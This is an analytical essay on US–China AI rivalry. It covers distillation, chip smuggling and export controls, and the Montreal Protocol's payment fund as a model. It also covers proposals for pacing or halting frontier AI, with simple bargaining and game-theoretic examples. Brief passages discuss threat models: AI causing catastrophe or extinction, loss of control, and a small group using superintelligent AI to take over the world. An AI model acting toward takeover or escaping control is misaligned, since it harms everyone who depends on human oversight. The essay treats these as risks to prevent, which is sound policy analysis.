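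Distillation lets a follower with access to a stronger model use it to improve its own. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how well this can work with its own model, R1. After DeepSeek trained a smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1, the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. It solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error.

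Developers forbid rivals to distill their models, but the ban is hard to enforce because a question sent for distillation can look like any other. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can check identities, limit the number of questions and hide the model's reasoning, though each step inconveniences honest customers. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. It therefore erodes a lead in models faster than a lead in compute.

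Chips also get past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. In November 2026 American investigators were examining Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that many lawmakers regard such rentals as a loophole, because the existing controls applied to shipments and not to remote use.

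BIS moved to close the loophole that month. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Enforcement also depends on politics. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. A buyer that expects such delays will take the conditions less seriously.

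China can also reduce its need for American chips. Its chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government blocks their sale to China, but export controls on chips also give these chipmakers a captive market. Beijing has sometimes turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. A follower that prefers slower progress to depending on the leader will not give up much for access.

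### Does selling chips preserve influence or give it away?

The Carnegie Endowment's survey of American strategies for AI exports (2024) places "control" at one end of the range, which means trying to keep the most advanced technology within a small club of allies. Supporters of selling, including Nvidia and some of Trump's advisers, argue that customers who build their systems around American chips and software find it costly to switch, and so remain open to American pressure. They add that every order Washington refuses becomes revenue for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Critics reply that a chip keeps working after the buyer breaks its promises, and that China would use American chips to overcome its main weakness in the AI race.

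The earlier bargaining example helps to separate these claims. Racing was worth 49 to the leader and 21 to the follower, and an even split of the gain from a restraint agreement gave them 59 and 31. Suppose the leader sells chips that raise the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Racing is now worth 42 to the leader and 28 to the follower, so an even split of the same gain gives them 52 and 38. The sale lowers the leader's payoff by 7, so the leader should charge at least 7 for the chips.

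If the leader rents out the same computing power and can end the rental when talks fail, the follower's outside option goes back to 21, the agreement again gives 59 and 31, and the leader also keeps the rent. This holds only if the follower has not already used the rented chips to train a model that closes the gap, so the leader would have to limit how much it rented out and monitor how the follower used it.

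By this reasoning, a government that wanted leverage over Chinese developers would have done the opposite of what the United States did in 2026. Washington allowed some H200s to go to China, where it cannot switch them off, but restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in third countries, where it can put pressure on the data centre's owner. It may have had good reasons, since the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip and Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad. BIS (2026) presents the remote-access rule only as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments.

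The case for selling chips is stronger when the buyer is not racing to build frontier AI. An Emirati or Brazilian data centre full of Nvidia chips does not bring its owner close to the frontier, and the owner will want newer chips in a few years. But this dependence gives the seller lasting influence only if the buyer expects fair treatment. Whatever the security merits of the cutoff, suddenly losing access to Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to keep a Chinese or open-weight model in reserve.

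The remote-access rule could also carry a safety condition, because it requires a licence instead of banning the service. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS could grant licences to data centres that report very large training runs and require their customers to test the resulting models for dangerous abilities. Chinese companies might refuse, but they would have something to gain by agreeing.

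## What did the Montreal Protocol achieve by paying countries to comply?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in a 1990 amendment they agreed to pay developing countries for complying. Almost every country eventually joined, including two large ones that had at first refused.

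### How the payments entered the treaty

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1987 the rich members agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help.

China and India would not join on those terms. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of its CFCs. Both governments thought that the countries responsible for the damage should pay to repair it, and neither wanted to hold back industries it had only begun to build. By 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. *The Experience of the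 Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate from the time that the two countries would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. This expected growth gave them leverage because it could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

China proposed a global fund in 1989. It wanted industrialised countries to pay for all of it and to supply the more expensive substitutes for CFCs free. China also exported refrigerators and other goods that depended on CFCs, so it had a commercial reason to keep up with the new technology. India worried more about depending on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make, so it pressed for outright transfer of the technology. Many manufacturers resisted this because they held the patents.

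In London in June 1990, the members agreed on a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined, according to the official record, the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The extra $80 million was for China and India, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar offer at the meeting, pledging at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Donors therefore did not have to pay for countries that had not yet joined, and China and India could see roughly how much money would be available if they did.

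The Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. That August, the Indian government told the upper house of parliament that joining would cost the government nothing because the fund would meet the extra costs (Rajya Sabha, 1990). At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). India joined in 1992.

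India got less than it had asked for on technology. Members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", which left the patents with their owners.

### What the fund pays for, and who decides

A developing country qualifies if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. The fund pays its "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment and $300,000 on patents and retraining, but will save $400,000 on materials. The fund would pay the net cost of $1.9 million. The list of costs that the members drew up in London also covers factories that have to close early or stand idle.

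The Montreal Protocol left room for bargaining over how much a country would be paid. India asked for $250 million to stop producing CFCs, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. After four years of argument, India accepted $82 million, spread over ten years (Down To Earth, *To fix the hole*, 2000).

An executive committee of seven members from donor countries and seven from recipients controls the money. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 members vote, a proposal backed by all seven donors and only three recipients fails because it lacks a majority of the recipients. The committee has also been willing to refuse requests. At its third meeting it rejected every work programme that the World Bank and the UN agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and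 overlapped.

According to the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's members decide every three years how much to add to the fund, based on an expert panel's estimate of what developing countries need to comply. This lets them adjust the amount as costs change, but recipients have to trust that donors will keep paying. As early as 1992, UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* mentioned that a great many countries had failed to pay their contributions.

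Recipients have some protection against this. Under the 1990 amendment, a developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the other members. They must then consider its case, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. In practice, each side's obligations therefore depend on whether the other side meets its own.

Donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by 2025, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026, and 86% of them were complete. Developing countries have stopped using CFCs, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and three other kinds of chemical that the treaty controls. They should stop using HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, by 2030. The fund counts 510,094 tonnes of production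 and consumption phased out, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. The $3.90 billion comes to about $7,600 a tonne, which overstates the cost because some of the money paid for cuts in gases that warm the climate without harming ozone.

### Trade restrictions and payments together

No world government can force a country to keep a treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties have to change countries' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest, and that most fail to. A treaty that succeeds is self-enforcing, meaning each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating.

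The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with non-members to make staying out expensive. They banned imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990, and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered another ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts advised against it because detecting traces of the chemicals would have been very expensive or impossible, and the members dropped the idea in 1993.

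Threats to ban trade often fail because a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because members feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, so a ban would protect their own industries as well as the ozone layer. In a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange (2009), he writes that the payments left developing countries no worse off for joining, and that the threatened restrictions would hurt them if they refused. The payments also made the threat look fair, which mattered to governments that suspected rich countries of holding back their development.

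An example with invented numbers shows how a trade ban and payments work together. Switching to new chemicals costs a country 10, and the ozone this saves is worth 2 to it, so joining would leave it 8 worse off. A trade ban that costs it 5 if it stays out is not enough to make it join, because joining would still leave it 3 worse off than staying out. Adding a payment of a little over 3 would be enough. Without the ban, donors would have to pay more than 8. If they pay the full 10 and the ban is in place, the country gains 2 by joining and loses 5 by refusing.

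The ban also hurts non-members more as the membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI would spread in the same way.

### How much did the money contribute?

The OECD study examined which countries joined, when they joined and how much of the chemicals they used. It concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade restrictions from those of the fund. The order of events still gives some indication of what each contributed. Members had agreed on the trade restrictions in 1987, but China and India stayed out until there was also a fund. DeSombre explains that the restrictions were not enough to bring them in because both made their own CFCs and could have led a separate trading bloc of countries outside the treaty.

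South Korea joined in 1992, apparently more because of the trade restrictions than the money. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected switching to cost far more than any help from the fund would cover. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and they went mainly to markets that the trade restrictions threatened to close.

The OECD study also reports that very few developing countries joined before the fund existed. UNEP's attendance list for the London meeting suggests this is overstated, since Egypt, Malaysia, Thailand and others were already members. They may have expected the fund, which governments had been discussing for a year, or the trade restrictions may have been enough to persuade countries that bought their CFCs abroad. Another 17 countries joined in the year after the meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of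 the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Most likely, the money was decisive for China, very important for India, and less important for countries that depended on trade with members.

Industry also made the fund's job easier. DuPont, the leading American producer of CFCs, had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within five years if companies had the right incentives. Some American firms already had patents on the next generation of chemicals, and Rabe (2026) argues that these firms saw a strategic advantage in a treaty that would speed up adoption of the new chemicals. Switching cost less than companies had predicted, and some factories saved money by redesigning their processes. Part of what the fund counts as its achievement would therefore probably have happened without it, but later.

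### Recipients who could raise the price

The grace period and the payments together did little to discourage developing countries from using more CFCs. These countries could legally increase their use until 1999, when the treaty froze consumption at its average level from 1995 to 1997. A country that expanded before then got a higher limit, and it could expect the fund to pay for closing the extra factories. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons fell 88% in the European Community but rose 95% in China and 193% in India, according to the OECD study. Much of that growth would have happened anyway, as more people could afford refrigerators, but the rules gave neither government a reason to slow it down.

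In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting a halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee stopped such requests by deciding that the fund would not pay to convert or close plants built after August 1995, and that a country had to show that its total consumption was falling before it could get money for a plant. By 1999, however, China made 90% of the world's halons, which strengthened its position in any later negotiation.

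Researchers disagree about which side gained more from this bargain. DeSombre worried that recipients would keep demanding more, citing Malaysia's 1999 warning that it would delay its phase-out unless more money arrived. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, instead argues that developing countries had a strong position in the payment talks but did not exploit it. It also identifies the ten-year grace period as a source of instability. Developing countries eventually gave up the main chemicals, so DeSombre's worst fear did not come true.

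The different deadlines also created a black market. While CFCs were still legal in developing countries and heavily taxed in the United States, garages that recharged car air conditioners with smuggled CFCs could make up to $2,000 on a canister. A 1995 industry estimate put black-market purchases at up to a fifth of the CFCs then in use.

### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

The most serious known violation came after 2010, the deadline for developing countries to stop producing CFCs. It involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The gas stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so scientists can calculate how quickly its concentration should fall once production ends. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The most likely explanation was that someone was making the chemical again.

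Measurements from around the world showed new emissions, but not exactly where they came from. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes when the wind carried polluted air from mainland China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined these records with models of how air moves, and in 2019 traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, accounting for at least 40% of the global rise. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite this finding as a challenge to the treaty.

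The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, interviewed Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and acted against illegal producers. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level.

The fund had helped China to phase out CFCs, so the episode shows that paying to convert a factory does not remove the temptation to return to the old chemical. Outsiders were able to detect the violation without China's permission, but the emissions went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of them.

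### How far the comparison with AI holds

The countries the fund paid were not competing with the donors for a decisive advantage. Better refrigerants for Chinese factories did not threaten American security, and every member gained when another stopped using CFCs. By contrast, a payment to a rival AI developer could help it buy chips or hire researchers for the next round of competition. Barrett calls the conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favourable", and Pfluger doubts that governments can reproduce them even for other environmental problems.

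Another difference is that CFCs were easier to replace than frontier AI would be. People who buy refrigerators want cold food and do not care which chemical keeps it cold. A hospital might likewise be satisfied with using another country's AI model, but a government that wants the strongest AI in the world would not. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements, whereas a developer that gives up frontier research has no similar product to sell instead.

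Only part of the cost of restraint in AI can be measured. Suppose an agreement requires a developer to leave a quarter of a $3 billion cluster of chips idle for a year, and the chips last five years. The idle capacity costs about $150 million, a figure an auditor could check. The lost chance of overtaking the leader is harder to value. In the earlier bargaining example, the follower needed a payment of at least 12 to accept an agreement that locked in the leader's position. If it expected to win half of all races, it would ask for 26. A committee could not settle a dispute over those odds by inspection.

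The sums would also be much larger. All the money donors pledged to the Multilateral Fund in more than three decades would buy fewer than two such clusters.

Violations would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run releases no gas that monitors could pick up in the atmosphere. Inspectors would have to count chips or watch data centres, often with the host government's cooperation. A five-year delay in noticing a violation did limited harm to the ozone layer, but it would be disastrous in a race where the leader is months ahead.

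An AI agreement could still use some of the treaty's rules. It could pay for audits, security and idle chips, and deal with the question of who wins in other terms. It could give recipients equal votes, and release them from their limits if the money stopped. Negotiators could also set a cut-off date before talks begin, so that nobody builds a data centre to be paid for closing it.

The procedure for tightening the treaty may be as valuable as the payments. Two-thirds of the members, including a majority of the rich members and a majority of the developing ones, can bring forward the deadline for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The decision binds everyone six months after they receive formal notice, even those who voted against it. The members used such adjustments to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. AI agreements would need a similar procedure, since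 any limit on compute soon goes out of date.

The treaty's experience with trade suggests that an AI agreement should control chips, which resemble the CFCs themselves. Trager and colleagues propose banning imports of goods whose makers used uncertified AI. That ban looks more like the one the treaty's members dropped, on electronics cleaned with CFCs.

Payments on this model would suit countries that import chips but have no frontier developer, such as Malaysia or Brazil. These countries would lose little by accepting safety rules, and donors could calculate most of the cost of compliance. The Multilateral Fund already pays to train customs officers, and a similar fund for AI could train them to track chip shipments.

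## Could the United States trade its compute lead for a slowdown with China?

A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would not be enough for China, which has frontier developers of its own and some hope of overtaking the leader. The United States would have to offer China more than the cost of compliance, or threaten it with something worse than a slowdown. The largest American asset for either purpose is compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China.

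Three proposals would use that lead in different ways. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes using it as a threat. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends giving it up in a deal called Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stopping the race altogether. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

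| Proposal | The United States gives up | China gives up | China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling for pacing | Some of its speed, and the use of its threat | Some of its speed | Relief from the threat, and a chance of reaching first place later |
| Plan A | Its lead, and the secrecy of its research | Secret research, and its chance of winning a race | American research, and time to catch up |
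| MIRI's agreement | Larger training runs, and eventually its lead | Larger training runs | A founding seat on the governing council |

### Throttling as a threat

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". A deal therefore has to slow American companies too, and leave China some way to take the lead. They argue that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get Beijing to sign. Washington must also promise not to throttle if China agrees, because China would have less reason to sign if it expected throttling either way.

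In the earlier bargaining example, the deal failed when the follower expected to catch up and also thought racing no riskier than an agreement. The follower valued racing at 45 and the leader valued it at 49, for a total of 94, but they had only 90 to divide. Suppose throttling would halve the follower's chance of winning, from 50% to 25% by the follower's estimate and from 30% to 15% by the leader's. Racing would then be worth 22.5 to the follower and 59.5 to the leader. The total falls to 82, so a deal is possible. For example, both would do better than racing if the leader got 63 and the follower got 27.

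Compute is the obvious thing to restrict. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences for H200 chips, the American lead in compute would double in 2027, from six times what Chinese companies can use to 12 times.

By 2030 the effect of strict controls would depend mostly on how fast China's own chipmakers expand. If they expand slowly, the gap would be 17-fold under strict controls and fivefold if Washington let Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. If they expand quickly, the gap would be fivefold under strict controls and threefold without them. The threat is therefore strongest in the next few years, and it will sway Beijing less if Beijing expects its chipmakers to expand quickly.

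Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes this kind of bargaining. Thorbecke wants safety talks kept separate from the economic contest, so that each government can learn what the other fears and suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. Otherwise, a dispute over tariffs could end cooperation on AI accidents. This is a good reason to keep a hotline out of trade negotiations, but a weaker reason to keep a slowdown out of them. A slowdown would require both countries to give up far more than a hotline does, and Washington would have little to offer for one if it could not bargain with chips and trade.

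### Plan A: letting other countries catch up

*AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Developers make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Development pauses in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restarts in 2040, according to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

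The AI Futures Project regards the loss of the American lead as one of the benefits of such a deal, though most American negotiators would see it as a drawback. The group argues that even if AI companies aligned their systems, a tiny group of people could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and might use it to take over the world. Having many companies at the frontier would prevent that. The group also doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead, or would slow down alone to make its AI safer, which would make the lead less valuable for the United States to keep.

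In Plan A, openness replaces the lead as a source of security. If all research is public, each country can see what the others are doing and enforce the agreed limits. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", adapted from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The name implies that each side could destroy the other's data centres if it caught the other cheating.

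*Agreements Have a Clock* tests Plan A with a model of two countries. In the model, the agreement holds only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a cheater would need six months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, and the other country would take four months to discover the work. The other country would then have two months to respond. If the cheater needed only three months, the other country would discover the work too late.

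A country with a long lead can survive detecting cheating late, because the cheater first has to catch up. Plan A removes that protection by making the countries equal. The model also has a second stable outcome in which both countries race, so a deal is not guaranteed even if it would benefit both.

An agreement in 2029 could also come too late, because the AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. Even in the group's optimistic scenario, the plan succeeds "only in the nick of time". The group would like governments to adopt something similar soon.

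### MIRI's agreement: a halt to larger training runs

Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 operations. A thousand H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak rate, would reach that limit in about a month. DeepSeek's R1 used roughly four times that limit in training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

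Member countries would locate their AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and check what they are used for. The chips could still run existing AI, so hospitals and software companies would keep the models they have. The halt might last for decades.

The limit would make most of the American compute lead useless for training, since anyone with a thousand chips could reach it. The lead would still be useful for deployment. With nine times the chips, American companies could run about nine times as many copies of a given model.

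Scher and colleagues list losing the technological lead as a downside for the United States. But the ban might protect that lead at first, because American companies already have models trained far above the limit and Chinese developers could not legally train anything on that scale. If Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, Beijing would want access to the American models before it signed. The proposal offers other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that refuse. Washington could make China a similar offer.

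China would get equal standing from the start. It and the United States would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and others could be added later.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. China's consent would therefore add perhaps 18 months to a halt, and a longer halt would depend on the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the two powers lead, and they would allow members to use some kind of force to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed.

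The proposal makes sense to a government that thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and propose stages that start with smaller steps.

### When self-interest would be enough

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would stop developing superintelligence without payments or threats. In their model each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which is completely safe but lowers its chance of winning. Their answer depends on four quantities:

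- the gap in capability between the leader and the follower;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control of the AI, compared with the value of winning;
- the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by *C*. The leader wins 80% of the time if both states race or both pause. If only the follower races, its chance of winning doubles to 40%.

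If the leader pauses, the follower can expect 0.2 from pausing and 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) from racing, so it pauses only if *C* is greater than 2.3. The leader is easier to persuade. If the follower races, the leader can expect 0.6 − 0.06*C* from pausing and 0.68 − 0.15*C* from racing, so it pauses once *C* passes 0.9.

| Cost of a catastrophe, if winning is worth 1 | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
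| Below 0.9 | Races | Races |
| 0.9 to 2.3 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 2.3 | Pauses | Pauses |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Subversion and Safe Harmony. They also describe a fourth, Trust, in which each state will do whatever it expects the other to do, pause or race. This can happen in the simplified version when the two states are level. If racing alone would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable for any *C* between about 1.2 and 4.7. As in the stag hunt, each state then needs only a reason to believe that the other will pause.

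In the middle row of the table, a leader that fears a catastrophe pauses while the follower keeps going and narrows the gap. Giving the loser a share of the benefits can help. If the loser received 0.3 instead of nothing, the follower would pause once *C* passed 1.3 instead of 2.3. In the full model too, states can pause at a lower cost of catastrophe when the winner's advantage is smaller. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes pausing more attractive, because a state gives up less by leaving a race that may have no winner.

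In practice, the outcome depends on how large governments believe the cost to be. Roussel and colleagues think room for a moratorium is limited but growing as concern about AI rises. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model's assumption that a pause removes all danger favours the paper's conclusion, since a secret programme could continue during a real pause.

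### Amodei: seek a deal and keep the export controls

In a post on 6 December 2026, Amodei said that American companies should not pause AI development unless China did too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He rated the chances of China joining a global pause as "very low", and added, "but we should try".

He thinks a slowdown that requires no signed agreement is more realistic. Democracies would put controls on AI, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

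Rhodium Group explains why people who want to slow AI down also tend to want stricter export controls. If AI that builds its own successors is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely slow down only if something also slows China. Either an agreement or a shortage of chips could do that. Goldstein and Salib treat throttling as something to bargain with, whereas Amodei sees the controls as a substitute for a bargain he thinks will probably never happen.

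This makes Amodei's plan less dependent on Chinese consent but also removes a reason for China to cooperate. Suppose controls halve China's chance of winning to 15% and stay in place whatever China does. If China believes the risk of catastrophe is 30% with racing and 10% with a joint slowdown, racing is worth 10.5 to it and slowing down is worth 13.5, so it has a small reason to slow down. If it thinks the risk is 10% either way, both options are worth 13.5 and it gains nothing by slowing down. The plan therefore relies on China's leaders concluding for themselves that racing is more dangerous.

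### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI but agreed on few limits to it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Thorbecke reports that the two governments said in 2026 that they would resume official talks on AI safety, which had been suspended for two years.

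Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The official Chinese summary, People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI as one of the eight items. The governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

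CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in any of this, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026) had expected a similar outcome in the week of the visit, with no sweeping agreement to slow AI but a possible opening on its most dangerous risks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had asked for somewhat more, including shared AI research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

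Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, which goes further than the nuclear accord of 2024. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A news summary from BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adds that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

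None of these agreements limits how much compute either country may use or how fast it may advance. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still open after the Shenzhen meeting. A consultant told Ng that the two sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. Trump and Xi planned to meet a fourth time, in Miami in mid-December.

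### What China wants

Xi takes the risks of AI more seriously in public than Trump does. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control. In September the two governments agreed to base their relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A deal that limited both countries equally would fit those words better than one that preserved an American lead.

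Chinese commentators with links to the state suspect that a slowdown would serve to contain China. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that discussions of safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw little difference between Amodei, who called for a slowdown, and the American politicians who rejected it. They thought both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts asked for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance of AI. Their suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports export controls.

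Beijing may not be trying to win the race that Americans want to slow. Chan thinks its aims are mainly economic, but adds that China's military and security agencies have also long sought to use AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy some observers call "fast follow". In this strategy, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it accepts that its models may lag and tries to win by putting AI to use faster than America does.

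*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some Chinese companies may nonetheless be pursuing it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

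If China is a fast follower, limits on frontier training would hurt it relatively little, and Washington might get it to agree in exchange for modest concessions, which could include chips for running AI. The MIRI agreement would allow this, because inspectors would check that buyers used the chips for permitted purposes. But a fast follower would also be reluctant to sign anything that kept it from catching up once its own chip industry is ready.

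### Would a slowdown help China?

American opponents of a slowdown think China would use the time to overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same complaint.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation and might steal algorithms or whole models, so weaker American models would give them less to copy. Lifland and colleagues, who also worked on Plan A, suggest that the United States might start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad.

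The disagreement is about how fast Chinese developers could advance with nothing new to copy. Suppose the American lead is eight months of progress at full speed, and American companies slow to half speed. If Chinese companies could move at 70% of full speed by themselves, they would gain a fifth of a month every month. After two years they would have gained 4.8 months, cutting the American lead to 3.2 months. If they could manage only 40%, they would not catch up while the slowdown lasted.

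So in either case, the US lead could be large enough to allow the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants, but it might not be large enough for a slowdown of five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that even if the leader stays ahead during a slowdown, a follower would later need less time to catch up. The United States would therefore have less room for error afterward.

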